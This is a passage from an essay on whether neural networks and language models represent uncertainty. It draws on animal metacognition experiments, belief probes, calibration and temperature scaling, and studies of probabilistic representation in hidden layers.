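Animals that rarely opt out are harder to interpret. Six capuchin monkeys easily learned a third response, "middle", for boxes of medium density when it could earn a reward. They hardly used the third response when the same boxes marked the border between sparse and dense and it only skipped the trial. The experimenters then raised the timeout for a mistake to 90 seconds, long enough for about 30 trials, and five of the six still hardly used it. Pigeons have been just as reluctant to opt out, even for food. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence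 that opting out is not mere conditioning, which capuchins and pigeons are good at. But the capuchins' reluctance doesn't show that they were sure of their answers, since they may have been in doubt but unable to use that doubt to decide when to opt out.

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, show that we can learn little from a record of opt-outs alone. They used about 3,000 trials in which a macaque classified boxes on a scale of 60 densities as "sparse" or "dense", or skipped the trial, and fitted two models to his responses. In the associative model, the tendency to answer "sparse" or "dense" weakens towards the middle of the scale, where errors are common, until skipping becomes more attractive. In the metacognitive model, the monkey skips a trial whenever the density he perceives falls between two limits, which the best fit put at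 27.1 and 34.2. The associative model's predicted proportions were off by 0.019 on average, and the metacognitive model's by 0.014. But when the researchers fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, the average difference was only 0.0013. The two models can produce almost the same curve, so no experiment that measures only this curve can decide between them.

### Rats that wait

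Evidence from inside the animal can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues gave rats a mixture of two smells, and the rats had to choose a side according to which smell was stronger. Medical Xpress (2008) describes a version in which a correct choice earned a reward only after a long delay and a wrong choice earned nothing. The rats could stop waiting at any time and start a new trial. Waiting was useful only after a correct choice, so a rat should wait longer the more confident it is.

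A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect should be. Suppose that after a correct choice the reward has an even chance of arriving in each four-second period, if it has not arrived already. A rat that starts with a confidence of 0.9 and has received nothing after four seconds should now have a confidence of

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.82

If it gives up once its confidence falls below 0.5, it will wait nearly 13 seconds. A rat that starts at 0.6 will give up after little more than two. The test therefore combines two of the criteria, since the rat lowers its confidence on the evidence that no reward has come, and then declines to wait any longer. A single trial also gives a graded measure, whereas an opt-out gives only a yes or a no.

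The rats were more willing to wait when the theory predicted higher confidence. Kepecs and colleagues also recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and found many neurons whose firing closely matched the predictions of models of confidence. Learned associations between smells and outcomes could not easily explain the pattern. A later experiment, *Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*, tested whether the region plays a causal role by inactivating it. The rats chose between the smells as accurately as before, but their waiting times no longer reflected confidence properly. So the rats need the region to act on their confidence, though not to make the choice. In another study of rats, *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, waiting time reflected confidence much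 more faithfully than reaction time did.

### From standards for belief to standards for doubt

Researchers can intervene far more precisely on language models than on rats, but they cannot rely on rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein note that economists can elicit people's credences by paying them for accurate forecasts. One method, the Brier score, pays someone who announces a credence of x in a proposition $1 − (1 − x)² if it turns out to be true and $1 − x² if it turns out to be false. A person whose real credence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents if they announce 0.7 but only 70 cents if they announce 1, so they earn more on average by being honest. A language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model with a probe, a separate program that tries to decode from some of the model's activations whether the model treats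 a sentence as true. They propose four standards for what the probe finds: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The more fully a representation meets these standards, the more sense it makes to call it a belief.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects the model ought to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. For credences, the equivalent is a good score under a rule like Brier's. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest testing claims the model could not know, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Such tests help researchers recognise doubt, but a state can be doubt without passing them. Someone who wrongly doubts that they can learn Italian is still unsure, and so was the monkey who drew his boundary at 9, though he was unsure in the wrong place.

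High accuracy can also mislead researchers about what a probe detects. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false sentences with high accuracy, but their data contained no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had picked up a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original data. Similarly, a probe for uncertainty might respond to rare words, which tend to occur in difficult questions.

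Coherence, as Herrmann and Levinstein define it, covers more than the laws of probability. A model's confidence should also stay the same when a claim is reworded, so that it is as confident that the cup is to the right of the dog as that the dog is to the left of the cup. These requirements apply to uncertainty too, but meeting them is not enough to show that a state is uncertainty. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "believed by most Westerners" could be mistaken for truth if coherence were the only test. Similarly, the share of people who believe a claim could be mistaken for a model's own uncertainty about it. If everybody had a consistent opinion on every question, these shares would obey the laws of probability exactly. A model could represent that 60 per cent of people believe in life after death and have no doubts of its own about it.

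Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for every subject, from geography to arithmetic. Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, set a similar standard for brains, where a confidence signal should arise whatever the source of the information and should guide more than one kind of behaviour. Guiding several behaviours matters to whether a state is uncertainty at all, while a single code for all subjects matters mainly to the researcher. A person's doubts about faces and sums would still be doubts if they depended on different neurons, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model which tracked truth differently for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and expect the way it is applied to change as methods improve.

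Use, the requirement that the model's output depend on the representation in the right way, needs the most adjustment. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple as the best protection from rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation. But this shows only that it uses a true-or-false verdict. To show that it uses a degree of confidence, researchers would have to lower the confidence slightly and see its behaviour change while its verdict stays the same. The model might still recommend the umbrella but add a warning or ask how heavy the rain is, and it should be more careful if the person is carrying a valuable painting. The experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex had this form, since it changed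 how long the rats waited without changing their choices.

### How much of the role is enough?

Requiring all five criteria would exclude far too much. Some people who never hedge will announce that it will be sunny, yet check the forecast before they go sailing. They are clearly unsure about the weather. The capuchins, most of the wild macaques and the Zen monk would also fail.

If any one of the five were enough, the thermostat with an error reading would qualify once an engineer had wired it to leave the heating alone whenever the likely error was more than two degrees. Like the dolphin, it would not act when its information was poor.

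In 1972 David Lewis suggested a way to avoid both extremes. He defined mental states by what everyone accepts about their causes and effects, and allowed that a state might fit most of these claims without fitting all of them. The person who never hedges then qualifies easily. But an engineer can make the thermostat qualify too. Its error reading already changes when the sensor gets worse. If a small wiring change made it take another measurement before acting whenever the error was large, it would meet three of the five criteria: revision, seeking information and not committing.

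Lewis later allowed for greater departures from the normal role. In a 1980 paper he described a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and who doesn't want it to stop. Lewis argued that the madman is still in pain because he is in the state that has the usual causes and effects of pain in other people. Similarly, a person who shows no outward signs of doubt could still be uncertain if they are in the state that makes most people hesitate. This argument is hard to apply to a new kind of machine, because there is no normal population in which its state has the usual effects. Thousands of copies of the same network would not provide one, since the effects missing in one copy would be missing in all of them.

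The range of things a state affects is a better guide than the number of criteria it meets. Smith and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to opt out in a density task and then opted out appropriately when comparing line lengths or ellipse shapes, although they received no immediate feedback on those comparisons. Nobody had connected difficulty with ellipses to the opt-out response in advance. The person who never hedges counts as uncertain for the same reason, because one state of doubt about the weather explains why they check the forecast, pack a raincoat and turn down a bet. The thermostat's error reading affects only the two things the engineer wired to it. One could still call the thermostat uncertain about the temperature in a very thin sense, much as Chalmers allows that thermostats have generalised attitudes, as long as nobody expects anything from it beyond those two effects.

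The monk is the hardest case because his doubt affects only his other thoughts. If he saw dark clouds, he would become more confident that it would rain and less confident that the path would stay dry. If that is enough, a state can count as uncertainty because it fits with other states and changes with evidence, even if it has no effect on behaviour. A network with a rich enough set of states related in this way could then be unsure without ever hesitating. Alternatively, the monk counts as uncertain only because of what he would do if he began to care about getting wet.

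## Does an output activation count as uncertainty by itself?

The monk's doubt about the rain affects his other thoughts, but the bear classifier's 0.85 affects nothing else in the network, because no further unit receives the output layer's activations. Rosa argues that a state is uncertainty only if it has effects typical of uncertainty. On this view, an output vector is a state of uncertainty if and only if the network is part of a larger system that uses the vector in the way an uncertain agent would. The vector is not uncertainty by itself, whether it contains a probability or encodes a question.

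An output activation counts as uncertainty only if the larger system uses it in the right way. Rosa's example is a network together with the algorithm that trains it. If the photograph shows a bear, the desired output is <1, 0, 0>. With an actual output of <0.85, 0.12, 0.03>, the differences are −0.15, 0.12 and 0.03, so the algorithm changes the weights to raise the score for "bear" and lower the other two. But it follows the same procedure for every output vector, including those that look completely certain, so Rosa concludes that this use doesn't make the output count as uncertainty.

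The size of the algorithm's correction depends on the network's error, not its doubt. The algorithm corrects an output of 0.85 for "bear" and would leave an output of 1 alone, which could look like a response to doubt. But if the photograph had shown a zebra, an output of 0.85 for "bear" would have been wrong by 0.85 and an output of 0.99 by 0.99, so the more confident network would have received the larger correction. People are usually the opposite, since the surer they are, the more evidence it takes to change their minds. Engineers also normally run the algorithm only during training, so the larger system that includes it no longer exists once the classifier is in use.

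### The layers before the last

The premise that a network does nothing with its output is true only of the final layer. Rosa defines point-wise uncertainty in terms of output vectors, but every earlier layer also produces an activation vector for each picture, and the next layer uses it. Even the raw scores of 3.0, 1.0 and −0.2 were used to compute the 0.85. They were an inner state of the network if we count the softmax step as part of it, and its output otherwise.

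*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) divides a network at any chosen layer into an upstream part, which produces an activation vector, and a downstream part, which turns that vector into an output. In this framework, the activations represent a property of the input if they carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and a vector could in principle misrepresent the property. The system that uses the vector can therefore be the rest of the same network.

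Researchers can test whether a model uses information in its activations by removing that information. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. The researchers remove only the information that the subject is singular from a hidden vector. If the model was using that information, the two probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. A switch to 99 per cent for "was" and 1 per cent for "were" would not be evidence of this, even if it made the answers worse. Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activations. For example, a model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If so, it should become more likely to accept the sentence once researchers correct the vector to mark a noun.

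Harding's examples are about grammar, but a hidden state of doubt could meet similar standards. In an animal classifier, for example, one layer might detect fur. When the fur is blurred, that layer's activations would make later layers rely more on the animal's outline. Uncertain agents typically turn to other evidence when their first source is poor, and here the shift is caused by a single vector, produced within one network for one picture. Rosa could fairly reply that the later layers are a larger system relative to the earlier one. But then a network can contain uncertainty on its own, and the argument from inert outputs applies only to the last layer.

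Having some effect does not make a hidden state uncertainty either. If it only lowers the final output from 0.9 to 0.6, and nothing uses the output, it is no more uncertainty than the 0.6 is. A correlation between the hidden state and the difficulty of the pictures is also not enough. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares such correlations to the information that a printed map of Toronto carries about the ink at the factory. People who navigate with the map don't use that information, so the map does not represent it for them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies criteria like Harding's to neural networks and quotes Dennett for the general principle that what a state is about depends on its function in the system.

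### What a language model gets back

Rosa's premise seems to hold for the last layer of a language model, even though each output helps to produce the next input, because a separate program, the decoder, comes between them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. If "Paris" takes up the stretch from 0 to 0.7 and "Lyon" the rest, the number 0.4 gives "Paris". The system then looks up the chosen token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it, and feeds this back into the network, as *N-GRPO* (2026) describes. The embedding of "Paris" is the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99.

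A larger system does use the probabilities, but hardly as an uncertain agent would. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that a meeting is in Paris says that they think it is in Paris, or checks. A decoder that samples from the same probabilities outputs "Paris" about seven times out of ten and "Lyon" the other three. A decoder that always takes the most likely token is no better, because it treats 0.51 and 0.99 alike. Other programs that work with the model can rarely do better, since they usually receive only the text, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

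Some trace of the doubt may still survive. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, the calculation for each new token uses hidden activations from earlier positions in the text as well as the tokens themselves. If those activations reflect a near-tie between "Paris" and "Lyon", later steps can use that information, even though the probabilities are not fed back into the model.

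Engineers can also arrange for the probabilities to return. In *Stream of Belief* (2026), the system does not pick a token at all. It takes the embeddings E(v) of all the tokens v in the vocabulary and averages them, weighting each by its probability p(v):

z = Σ p(v) × E(v)

This average, which the paper calls a belief token, becomes the next input. A probability of 0.51 for "Paris" now leads to a different input from a probability of 0.99, and so possibly to different text later. The network's weights are the same under both arrangements. On Rosa's view, the same output vector from the same network could therefore be uncertainty in the second system but not in the first. Functionalists accept this kind of dependence in other cases, such as when they say that a piece of metal is a key only if there is a lock that it opens.

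Belief tokens meet only half of Rosa's condition, because the effects also have to be of the right kind. If a model divides its probability between "big" and "large", feeding back the mixture passes on only an indecision about wording. Keeling and Street, and *Are language models rational?* (2024), both stress that these probabilities belong to tokens and credences to propositions, so some further principle has to connect them.

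### The unplugged network

A paralysed person can be unsure whether it is raining even though they cannot hesitate at the door or reach for an umbrella. Perhaps an output vector likewise needs only the disposition to produce the right effects, if something were connected to it, to count as uncertainty. Rosa's own account gives this objection some support because it is framed in terms of causal powers, and a thing can have a power that it never exercises. On that account, the diagnostic program is also implicitly uncertain about a pair of propositions before it has multiplied anything.

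The difficulty is that an engineer would have to add the part that hesitates. Suppose the engineer connects the classifier to a machine that waits whenever it receives a number between 0.2 and 0.9. The machine will wait when the classifier outputs 0.85, but it would also wait if it were connected to a barometer with a scale from 0 to 1, or to the minute hand of a clock, and the reading fell in that range. All three would cause hesitation if connected this way, yet the barometer and the clock are certainly not uncertain. The paralysed person needs no such addition, because their doubt already makes them wonder whether someone has closed the window, and it would affect what they do as soon as they could move. An isolated classifier is more like a piece of visual cortex in a dish, since its output has no such effects until it is connected to something that uses it.

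In Yetman's map example, people can exploit the information in a map if they can navigate by it, but not if they can only use it to soak up spilled milk. What they could do therefore depends on abilities they already have. By this standard, if a loose cable disconnects a classifier from a cautious campsite alarm for an hour, the classifier is like the paralysed person, because everything except the connection is in place. Rosa could still count it as part of the larger system. A classifier that nobody has connected to anything is different. Some cases between these two have no obvious answer, such as a network that engineers designed for an alarm they have not yet built.

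### Do the unclassified bears do any better?

Rosa holds that distributed uncertainty passes the test without a larger system. A network whose weights leave open whether all bears are mammals will be uncertain about some particular bears. Rosa counts this as the right kind of effect because doubt about a general question typically leads to doubt about particular ones.

But the network's supposed doubt about a particular bear is a blank output, which stands for neither "mammal" nor "non-mammal". This output is a point-wise state in the last layer, and the network does nothing with it. By Rosa's own argument, it counts as uncertainty only if a larger system uses it properly. So in an isolated network, the general uncertainty can't cause doubt about particular bears, because there is no such doubt.

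It is also questionable whether a network's distributed uncertainty causes its blank outputs. Rosa defends the causal claim in a footnote by contraposition: a network disposed to classify every bear as a mammal is not uncertain whether all bears are mammals, so a network that is uncertain about this is not disposed to classify every bear that way. But this is true by definition, since having distributed uncertainty about bears means being disposed to leave some of them unclassified, much as being a poor sleeper means tending to sleep badly. The weights do cause the blank outputs, but they would do so whether or not anyone called them uncertain.

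The simplest repair is to treat both kinds of uncertainty the same way. Rosa could either drop the requirement about effects and say that an isolated network has both kinds in a thin sense, or keep the requirement and say that the network has neither until a larger system makes proper use of its blank outputs. The second option fits the rest of the argument better, but it means giving up the claim that a network with model uncertainty is always uncertain itself.

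### Can training give the number its meaning?

A rival view is that an output means whatever training shaped it to mean, even if nothing ever uses it. Harding relates the three criteria to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory that the content of a state depends partly on a task that selection or learning has stabilised in the system. In a neural network, the obvious candidate for that stabilising process is training.

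Suppose that 70 per cent of the labels for "Thanks a lot" reviews are "sincere" and 30 per cent are "sarcastic". Training usually minimises a quantity called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label. If the network outputs q for "sincere", its expected cross-entropy on these reviews is

−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

| Output for "sincere" | Expected cross-entropy |
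|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The slope of the expression, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, so training pushes the output towards the frequency of the label. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) state in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that, for any number of labels, the expected cross-entropy has a single minimum, where the outputs equal the proportions of annotators who chose each label.

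This gives the number a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on a user. An output of 0.9 for these reviews would be wrong even if nobody ever used the network. Like the training algorithm, an instrument maker who calibrates a thermometer treats every reading alike, comparing each with a reference and correcting the difference, and this is how the scale comes to stand for temperatures. Rosa is right that the algorithm doesn't use the 0.85 as an uncertain agent would, but it may still be why the 0.85 stands for a probability.

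It is less clear what the probability refers to. Engineers often take a majority vote among the annotators and train on the winner. Every "Thanks a lot" review is then labelled "sincere", and the best possible output is 1. Tao and colleagues tested the effect of majority voting on an artificial set of points in three clusters, where the labels in the middle cluster split 70 to 30. They trained a small network on majority votes and then adjusted its confidence by a standard method, using majority votes again. The adjustment reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points when they counted the majority's label as correct, but increased it from 6.26 to 9.64 points when they drew the correct label from the actual split. The same outputs can therefore be good estimates of what the majority would say and poor estimates of what one annotator would say,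 and neither is an estimate of whether the writer was being sarcastic.

A pollster who finds that 70 per cent of people would call a remark sincere may be quite sure that it was sarcastic. The classifier has no second opinion of this kind, but a language model's estimate of what people would say can differ from its own stance. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes estimating a distribution from predicting a response and argues that the two aims can require conflicting probabilities. For example, suppose that seven in ten of the texts naming Australia's capital wrongly gave Sydney. A perfect model of those texts would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.7, while a good answer to the question would give it almost none. A model could produce the 0.7 as an accurate estimate of what people write without being in any doubt about the capital.

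Yetman argues that a representation's accuracy explains little until we know how the system uses it. A map of Toronto that correctly shows only the highways serves a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would. A driver who systematically reads a good map the wrong way round will reliably go astray. Similarly, an output of 0.7 could match the frequency of the labels exactly and still drive a machine that never hesitates. Training can explain what the number is about and when it is wrong, but even an accurate estimate needs something more to count as uncertainty.

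The appeal to training also assumes that the model has only one task. Harding notes that pretraining and tuning have different objectives, and that a language model may also pick up a new task from examples in a prompt. Harding stipulates the task to avoid having to choose among them.

### How good are the estimates?

If training makes the outputs into estimates, we can ask how accurate they are. When a model gives "bear" 0.85 and the animal turns out to be a zebra, the estimate isn't thereby false, since 15 per cent of such cases should turn out otherwise. Researchers therefore check calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy over many examples. Calibration is limited as evidence of doubt, because a model that answers with a confidence of 0.7 every time and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. A fixed label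 reading "70 per cent" would be equally well calibrated on a machine with that accuracy.

Rosa cites a 2017 paper in which Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident. They proposed a remedy called temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax step. Engineers choose T after training, using examples they set aside. With T = 2, the scores of 3.0, 1.0 and −0.2 become 1.5, 0.5 and −0.1, and the output for "bear" falls from 0.85 to 0.64. "Bear" is still the top answer, and the network's weights have not changed. Anyone who holds that the network was 85 per cent confident has to say whether it is now 64 per cent confident or whether its confidence is the same and only the scale has changed.

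The finding about overconfidence no longer holds in general. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand categories. The newer ones were more accurate but underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 per cent of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average. An older design, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8 per cent of the time, with an average gap of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1.

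When the researchers added fog, blur and other distortions to the photographs, all the networks became less accurate, but calibration worsened in the older ones and improved in the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset the newer networks' underconfidence. Their better calibration on foggy pictures therefore does not show that they detected the fog. Temperature scaling fitted on clear photographs also became harmful. For a network called EVA, it widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two most severe levels of distortion. The results did not fully carry over to medical images. On four sets of these, convolutional networks, old or new, were better calibrated than transformers, and on distorted skin images calibration worsened along with accuracy in every network tested.

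*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses cross-entropy to explain why language models start out well calibrated. Suppose a model assigns too much combined probability to the texts it rates above some threshold. Scaling those probabilities down would lower the cross-entropy, so training has not yet reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with little error of this kind. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for whole responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes the same decline as a general effect of the training that follows pretraining. Developers seldom publish calibration figures, so it is hard to tell how the latest models compare. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in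 the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The decline in calibration after reinforcement learning is also a problem for the view that training fixes what an output probability means. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibrated answers only for models trained with cross-entropy, and finds no theoretical reason to expect them after reinforcement learning. If an output probability was an estimate because training pushed it towards a frequency, then further training towards reward changes its function. A chatbot's 0.9 for "Paris" might no longer be an estimate of anything, only the strength of a tendency to write "Paris" because similar responses earned a reward.

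## Is it enough that uncertainty can be decoded from the activations?

Even if a chatbot's final probability of 0.9 for "Paris" is only a tendency to write "Paris", an earlier layer might contain an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Researchers can look for such an estimate with a probe, the kind of decoding program that Herrmann and Levinstein used to look for beliefs. They train the probe on one layer's activations, using inputs for which they know how uncertain an ideal observer would be, and test it on inputs kept out of the training. If the probe's answers are accurate on these, the layer contains enough information to work out that uncertainty.

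However, uncertainty can also be decoded from the input. An expert can work out from a blurred photograph how unsure one should be about the animal in it, but that doesn't make the photograph uncertain. A powerful enough probe could therefore decode uncertainty from a layer that merely passed the pixels on. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this the readout fallacy: a group of units can carry enough information for a probabilistic calculation without performing one.

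### Why a best guess is not enough

Suppose a campsite alarm has to estimate how far away a bear is. Its camera gives 10 metres and its microphone 14. The camera's errors have a variance (an average squared size) of 1 and the microphone's a variance of 4. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each reading by one divided by its variance:

(10 × 1 + 14 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 10.8

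The variance of this estimate is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so it is more reliable than either reading alone. If a motion sensor then gives 13 metres, also with a variance of 0.8, the two estimates get equal weight and the new estimate is 11.9.

On a foggy, windy night the variances might be 10 and 40 instead. The camera is still four times as reliable as the microphone, so the same two readings give 10.8, but with a variance of 8. The motion sensor's 13 should count ten times as much as the 10.8, so the best answer is 12.8. A network that kept only the 10.8 could not distinguish the case where the answer is 11.9 from the one where it is 12.8, so the activations of a network that gets both cases right must contain more than a best guess.

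Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, built a test on this idea. Their networks received the activity of two groups of 50 simulated neurons and had to estimate the quantity that both groups were responding to. The responses were noisy, and a multiplier called the gain varied each group's reliability from trial to trial. The networks' only training feedback was the true value, never a probability or a variance. Their estimates were still close to the best possible. A comparison model that weighted both groups equally, regardless of reliability, did much worse.

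One network also generalized to new conditions after training on only 50 examples, all with the two gains equal. Its error on new combinations of gains was 10.9 per cent above the optimum, and it correctly shifted weight towards the more reliable group as the ratio of the gains varied over a 25-fold range.

To test whether the hidden layer kept the uncertainty as well as the estimate, Orhan and Ma froze that layer, connected it to a new network with a third group of neurons, and trained only the new parts. The new network received information from the first two groups only through the frozen layer, yet it combined all three almost optimally. The test also worked with a hidden layer trained on a different task, coordinate transformation, which means adding an object's position relative to the eye to the eye's position in the head. The best way to combine those two inputs doesn't depend on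 how reliable each one is, so the first round of training hadn't required the network to track reliability.

Orhan and Ma concluded that the networks represent uncertainty implicitly. But if a layer contains information that its task never required, it may contain nearly everything that was in the input. Orhan and Ma expect uncertainty to be decodable from hidden layers in general, because even a few random combinations of the inputs preserve much of their information.

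### A network that copies its input

Kalburge and Lengyel test this worry with what they call a copycat network, whose hidden layer simply copies the input. Training a three-cue network on top of this frozen layer works as well as training one on top of Orhan and Ma's trained layer, because the new network can learn to weigh the raw cues itself. Success on this test therefore shows that a layer has kept the information needed to compute the uncertainty, but not that the layer has computed it.

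Kalburge and Lengyel propose two requirements. The layer must be sufficient, meaning a probe can recover the whole posterior (the probability distribution over possible answers given the evidence). It must also be minimal, meaning it contains nothing else about the input. In the bear example, with the original variances of 1 and 4, a camera reading of 11 and a microphone reading of 10 give the same result as readings of 10 and 14, an estimate of 10.8 with a variance of 0.8. A minimal code would be the same for both pairs, but the copycat's activations differ. The argument for minimality is that probabilistic calculations turn many different inputs into the same result, so a layer that has completed the calculation should no longer contain the differences between those inputs.

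A layer that meets both requirements is a strong probabilistic representation. A weak one keeps the extra details but stores the posterior separately enough that a linear readout, which takes weighted sums of the activations, can recover the posterior without those details.

To test for strong representation, Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks like Orhan and Ma's and attached two powerful probes to each hidden layer, one to recover the posterior and the other to reconstruct the input. They compared the results with those for the copycat and for a layer they had built to encode only the posterior. They tested for weak representation with a linear probe.

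The third task was Kalman filtering, the standard method for tracking something that changes over time, such as the position of a moving bear, from noisy measurements. At each step the filter combines its previous estimate with the new measurement, weighting each by its reliability. Orhan and Ma had thought it obvious that a network that does this well represents its own uncertainty, because the best estimate at each step depends on the variance at the previous one.

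| Task | Strong representation? | Weak representation? |
|---|---|---|
| Combining two cues | No. The posterior was decodable, but so was the input, about as well as from the copycat | Yes, but trivially, since a linear probe also works on the copycat |
| Coordinate transformation | No, for the same reason | In part. A linear probe did better than on the copycat, but its shortfall against the powerful probe was about the same as before training |
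| Kalman filtering | No. Some older measurements were lost, but the posterior was harder to decode than from the copycat | Little sign of it |

The Kalman result is the most surprising because the network had only 13 units for a sequence of 40 measurements, too few to store them all. Kalburge and Lengyel chose 13 because a filter that uses only the last 13 measurements is practically as good as one that uses them all. The network's estimates were accurate, yet the posterior became harder to decode as training went on. The same happened with five units, which are too few to store the measurements that the posterior depends on. Good performance on a task where reliability matters therefore does not prove that a network contains an ideal observer's uncertainty.

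Shrinking the networks that combined two cues gave a similar result. In principle, four numbers are enough for that task, but when the researchers cut the hidden layer in stages from 200 units to 6, accuracy fell considerably while the layer still had far more than four units.

In one condition, where the networks were trained on only the two lowest gains, they did discard information, but it was the wrong information. They ended up close to an observer who has the right best guess but is equally unsure every time. In the campsite example, this would be an alarm that gave 10.8 metres with the same margin of error on clear and foggy nights.

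The training rewarded only accurate estimates, so nothing encouraged the hidden layer to discard the raw cues or represent the variance in a simple form. The experiments therefore refute the claim that probabilistic representations arise automatically in networks that perform well, but they don't show that networks cannot form them. Kalburge and Lengyel consider it an open question which conditions would produce such representations, and suggest varying the network's depth, training objective and internal noise.

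### Doubt, or only fog?

Even a layer that discards most of the input might keep something other than uncertainty. If some activations rise whenever fog makes the bear hard to locate, they could represent doubt about its distance or just fog. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, call this representational indeterminacy. Orhan and Ma's networks have this problem too. In their network for coordinate transformation, fewer hidden units responded when the overall input was stronger, and this sparseness had a correlation of 0.81 with input strength. Orhan and Ma interpret the sparseness as a code for uncertainty, but the gain controlled both the strength of the input and its reliability, so the sparseness might equally encode strength.

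As a remedy, Lippl and colleagues suggest varying several sources of uncertainty. Fog and darkness that make the bear's distance equally uncertain should produce the same code, a property the researchers call source invariance. The code should also be specific to one question, so that doubt about the bear's distance is coded separately from doubt about its speed. Otherwise the code might reflect only a general effect of being uncertain.

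A second problem is that almost any way of handling uncertainty looks probabilistic under suitable assumptions. Consider a rule of thumb for estimating a car's speed, where *a* is larger the less the driver trusts the measurement:

estimate = a/(1 + a) × usual speed + 1/(1 + a) × measured speed

If cars usually do 50 on this road and the measurement is 52, the rule gives 51 when *a* is 1 and 50.5 when *a* is 3. Someone could invent this rule without knowing about probability, but it is exactly what probability theory prescribes if the usual speeds have a variance of 1 and the measurement errors a variance of *a*. Fitting a probabilistic model to behaviour in one task is therefore weak evidence that the system represents uncertainty.

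Lippl and colleagues respond by adding a second task. If an agent uses probabilities, researchers can work out its assumptions from the first task and predict what it will do in the second, at levels of uncertainty it has never met there. They call this probabilistic transfer. For example, a car that brakes hard stops in about v²/20 metres, where v is its speed in metres per second. At exactly 20 metres per second, it stops in 20 metres. If the speed is uncertain, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the average of v² is 20² + 5² = 425, and the expected stopping distance rises to 21.25 metres. Suppose an agent has learned about stopping distances only on clear days, and on its first foggy night it allows for the extra 1.25 metres. This is easy to explain if the agent uses probabilities, but there is no reason to expect it if the agent follows a rule of thumb learned on clear days.

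Combining cues is a poor test of this kind. Lippl and colleagues point out that a system could score each possible answer on how well it fits each cue, add up the scores and choose the answer with the highest total. It would choose the same answer as a system that combined probabilities, but its scores need not be probabilities. So Orhan and Ma's graft would not show probabilistic transfer even without the copycat objection.

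Lippl and colleagues propose these tests but do not run any, and the evidence they review is incomplete. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, by Hénaff and colleagues (2020), comes closest to showing source invariance. Fluctuations in how strongly individual neurons responded in the visual cortex of macaques reflected several sources of uncertainty. But the experiment recorded no behaviour, so it could not show whether the animals used this signal. In a 2008 experiment by Whiteley and Sahani, people judged which of two images had shifted further when one answer was worth more than the other. They chose almost optimally without immediate feedback, which suggests transfer but does not show what in the brain made it possible.

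Neuroscientists have a more general list of standards for deciding what a pattern of neural activity represents. Walker, Pohl and colleagues, in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, apply it to uncertainty. In the bear example, their four criteria come to this:

| Criterion | What should happen to the activity |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | It changes when the bear's distance becomes more uncertain |
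| Specificity | It still changes with uncertainty when the amount of fog stays the same |
| Invariance | It is the same in fog and in darkness if the distance is equally uncertain |
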